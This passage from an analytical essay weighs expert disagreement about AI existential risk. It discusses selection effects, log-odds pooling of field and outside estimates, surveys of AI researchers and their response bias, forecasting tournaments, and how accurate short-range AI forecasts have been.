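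Even strong selection only weakens the evidence that comes from the field's agreement. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% estimate of doom, and thinks the field would be 90% likely to agree on a high risk if the risk were real and 10% likely if it were not. Agreement should then raise the reader's estimate to 32%. If selection makes agreement 60% likely even when the risk is not real, the estimate should rise only to about 7%. It shouldn't fall below 5%, because agreement that was likely either way isn't evidence of safety. Nor can selection show that an 80% estimate is unreasonable, since the person who holds it may have evidence other than their colleagues' agreement. Bensinger objected to Sempere's dismissal of such estimates on roughly these grounds.

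Sempere feared that other people's arguments could no longer change his mind. If so, he thought, he might be making the question harder for himself than necessary. He could still learn by making predictions and seeing whose way of thinking best anticipates AI progress, by trying the latest models himself, or by deferring to people he trusts for independent reasons, such as the writer Gwern.

Predictions are the most public of these tests, but the results so far don't clearly favour either side. Bensinger recalled that around 2010 MIRI expected AI to advance through a better understanding of how intelligence works, and did not think adding computing power to an old method was the most likely route. Sceptics who expected slow progress have also done badly. Someone can also be right about how fast AI improves but wrong about whether people will keep control of it.

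## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or higher.

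AI researchers in general give lower figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (published October 2025), reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. Each respondent got one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% both when the question gave no deadline and when it specified the next hundred years, but 10% when it specified that the cause was human inability to control AI. The 10% is odd because losing control is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, so it should be less likely than a catastrophe from any AI-related cause. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the wording alone seems able to double the median. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, repeated it in 2024 and was still describing the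 new results as coming soon in 2025.

The two surveys are not quite comparable. The summit question covered every cause of extinction, and one attendee was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Other attendees did not count a future run by AIs as disempowerment if human values survived in it. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed quickly in that time, though this need not have raised researchers' estimates. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner, but their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

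Commenters on the summit results also objected to the guest list. One thought the organisers had mostly invited people from a single cluster of opinion, which the commenter guessed makes up about 30% of thinking on the subject, and had then given attendees memos by some of its most prominent members. An organiser largely accepted the point about the guest list but doubted that the memos had much influence. Another commenter listed five groups with distinct views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers, and an attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. It's unclear which way this biases the median, since more academics would probably have lowered it and more people from MIRI would have raised it.

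### What turns on the knowledge share

Suppose, despite these problems, that 25% is the field's estimate and 5% is the estimate of comparable people outside it. How far a reader should move from the second figure towards the first depends on k, the share of the gap that comes from knowing more. If b is the outside baseline and f the field's estimate, the reader's probability p in log-odds is

ln(p/(1−p)) = (1 − k) · ln(b/(1−b)) + k · ln(f/(1−f)).

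A baseline of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, and 25% has log-odds of −1.10. With k at 0.5, the reader's final estimate is halfway between them, at −2.02, or about 12%.

| k | Starting from 5% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 20% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |

The survey's wording leaves open which of the two baselines to use, and the choice matters about as much as a moderate change in k. The calculation also assumes that the baseline is unbiased. It could be too low if worried researchers avoid or leave AI research, or too high if they were more likely to answer the survey.

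### Who answered the survey

Critics raised that second possibility, non-response bias, soon after the results came out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part because many of them seemed to come from a doomer's perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking for work, and suspected that the people who reply are more junior or more eager to be heard. The article also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism.

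Part of Dietterich's complaint was that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher believes. But the three extinction questions didn't include this assumption, and the answers to them were similar or higher.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50. About 15% of the people contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size. Of those who started, 95% reached the end, which means that few could have quit because of the questions about extinction.

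Dietterich belongs to a different group, the 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing. Among respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Even if all 492 would have answered below 5%, that share would drop to 49% and the median would fall only just under 5%.

About 15,000 people never opened the survey, and this method can't put a useful limit on their opinions. Grace and her colleagues looked up public information on a sample of them. Researchers in industry and those with more than a thousand citations were less likely to respond, which supports Mitchell's guess about seniority, but neither group's answers differed much from the rest. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and researchers who had studied there gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for the lower response rate would raise the overall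 estimate slightly.

Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who have hardly considered the subject are unlikely to fill in a survey out of fear of AI, so an influx of worried people can't explain their 5%. This is good evidence against the charge that AI safety enthusiasts produced the result. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that convinced sceptics stayed away, because most of those sceptics would have thought about the subject.

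The respondents who had thought about it a lot or a great deal had a median of 9%. In log-odds, that is about a third of the way from 5% to the summit's 25%, but one third is only a rough estimate of k. It would be too high if people think about AI risk because they are already worried, a possibility Grace and colleagues point out. It could also be too low, because "a lot" of thought meant only enough to have views of one's own, and people who work on the problem full-time may have learned a good deal more.

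### Whether the worried know more

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure knowledge more directly by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from the AI safety literature and whether they agreed with statements such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". One idea was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better tended to agree less that the risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). The survey also covered scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI,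 compared with 41% of the others.

Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But scepticism may also cause unfamiliarity. As in Trammell's drop-out model, people who find the first article on AI risk silly are unlikely to reach the literature where these terms appear. The correlation of −0.23 is also small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of it may come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field found through a single fellowship programme. Those researchers knew slightly less than the other participants about ordinary machine learning, so knowledge could lower some estimates and raise others.

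In an experiment within the same survey, Field avoided the problem of people choosing their own reading by randomly assigning each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article on AI that left out existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to distinguish from chance. A large increase would have been good evidence that the sceptics hadn't heard the case. The null result is less informative, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey and five minutes of reading may not have the same effect as years of study.

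### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people much longer to learn from each other. Its results set off the EA Forum argument about whether worried forecasters had left to work on AI safety. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity, first alone and then in teams, and the organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. The median probability they gave for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Both numbers are far below the summit's, partly because extinction excludes futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

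Grace and colleagues report that the respondents were 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. The AI experts were only some of the 59, and the uncertainty range around their median is about 0.5% to 10%.

The specialists in nuclear and biological risks, who presumably knew much less about AI than the AI experts did, gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction caused by AI. In log-odds, this is four-fifths of the way from the superforecasters' estimate to the AI experts', so most of the gap between those two groups does not depend on specialist knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. A general sense that the world is fragile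 would explain both this correlation and the specialists' estimate for AI.

A shared community would have the same effect. A commenter on the announcement quoted the full report as saying that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. The nuclear and biological specialists may have picked up the arguments about AI there, in which case they did know something relevant that the superforecasters did not. The experts who finished were also an unusual group, since 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter who pointed this out suspected that those who stayed were especially open to strange ideas.

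Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change the forecasts of either the experts or the superforecasters. If the experts had knowledge they could pass on, the superforecasters should have become more worried as they heard it. Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, and easier to understand if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were about the long run, as one would expect of people whose friends and colleagues mostly share their views.

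Several participants blamed the format for the continued disagreement. They had dozens of questions to answer and argued in written comments with mostly anonymous teammates. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies. Low engagement could keep people from agreeing even if one side knew much more.

### Eleven people on each side

The same organisers tested this explanation in April and May 2023 by asking eleven people who were very worried about AI to work through their disagreement with eleven who were not. One organiser said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each and came to understand each other's arguments well. The worried group initially put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The Forecasting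 Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their later estimates as 20% and 0.12%, which narrowed the gap by about 8% in log-odds.

This makes it unlikely that the sceptics were sceptical because nobody had explained the case to them. The worried group changed its estimates just as little after hearing the sceptics' best arguments, so neither side seems to have had decisive information that the other lacked. But the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than most. Years of work on AI could also teach someone things that are hard to convey in an argument, such as a feel for how systems fail.

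The participants agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the death of half of humanity with a large fall in wellbeing, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the 200-fold disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong, so comparing the AI authors' undated 5% with figures that stop at 2100 requires caution.

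### Who has been right so far

Checking the accuracy of forecasts could help separate knowledge from disposition, because selection alone does not make people better at predicting. The earliest attempt to measure selection in this area looked at predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. AI Impacts estimated that selection made AGI researchers' predictions about two decades too early. Such an effect is plausible because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. But any such estimate depends on how much of the difference between those researchers and others one attributes to knowledge, and a heavily selected group may still turn out to be right. The wider field has since moved toward the AGI researchers' view. In 2022, surveyed AI authors gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by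 2060, and a year later that date had moved up to 2047.

The tournament allows a cleaner test because some of its short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of them in 2025. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On four measures, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Experts had given that an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%.

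These results suggest that the experts knew something about AI that the superforecasters did not, so k is probably above zero for questions about the pace of progress. But four related outcomes are a small sample, and specialists may just expect technology to advance quickly. The specialists were further off than the superforecasters on the 2024 cost of green hydrogen, predicting $3.50 per kilogram when it was about $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

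Accuracy on such questions is also only indirect evidence about doom, because none of them measured whether people will keep control of AI. When superforecasters were told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 to only about 1%. Much of their disagreement with the experts would therefore have remained even if they had accepted the experts' view of AI progress.

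The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. This is less surprising given that the most and least worried participants had made similar short-range forecasts. In the 2023 project, the organisers searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. The best one they found was expected to close about one percentage point of a 25-point gap.
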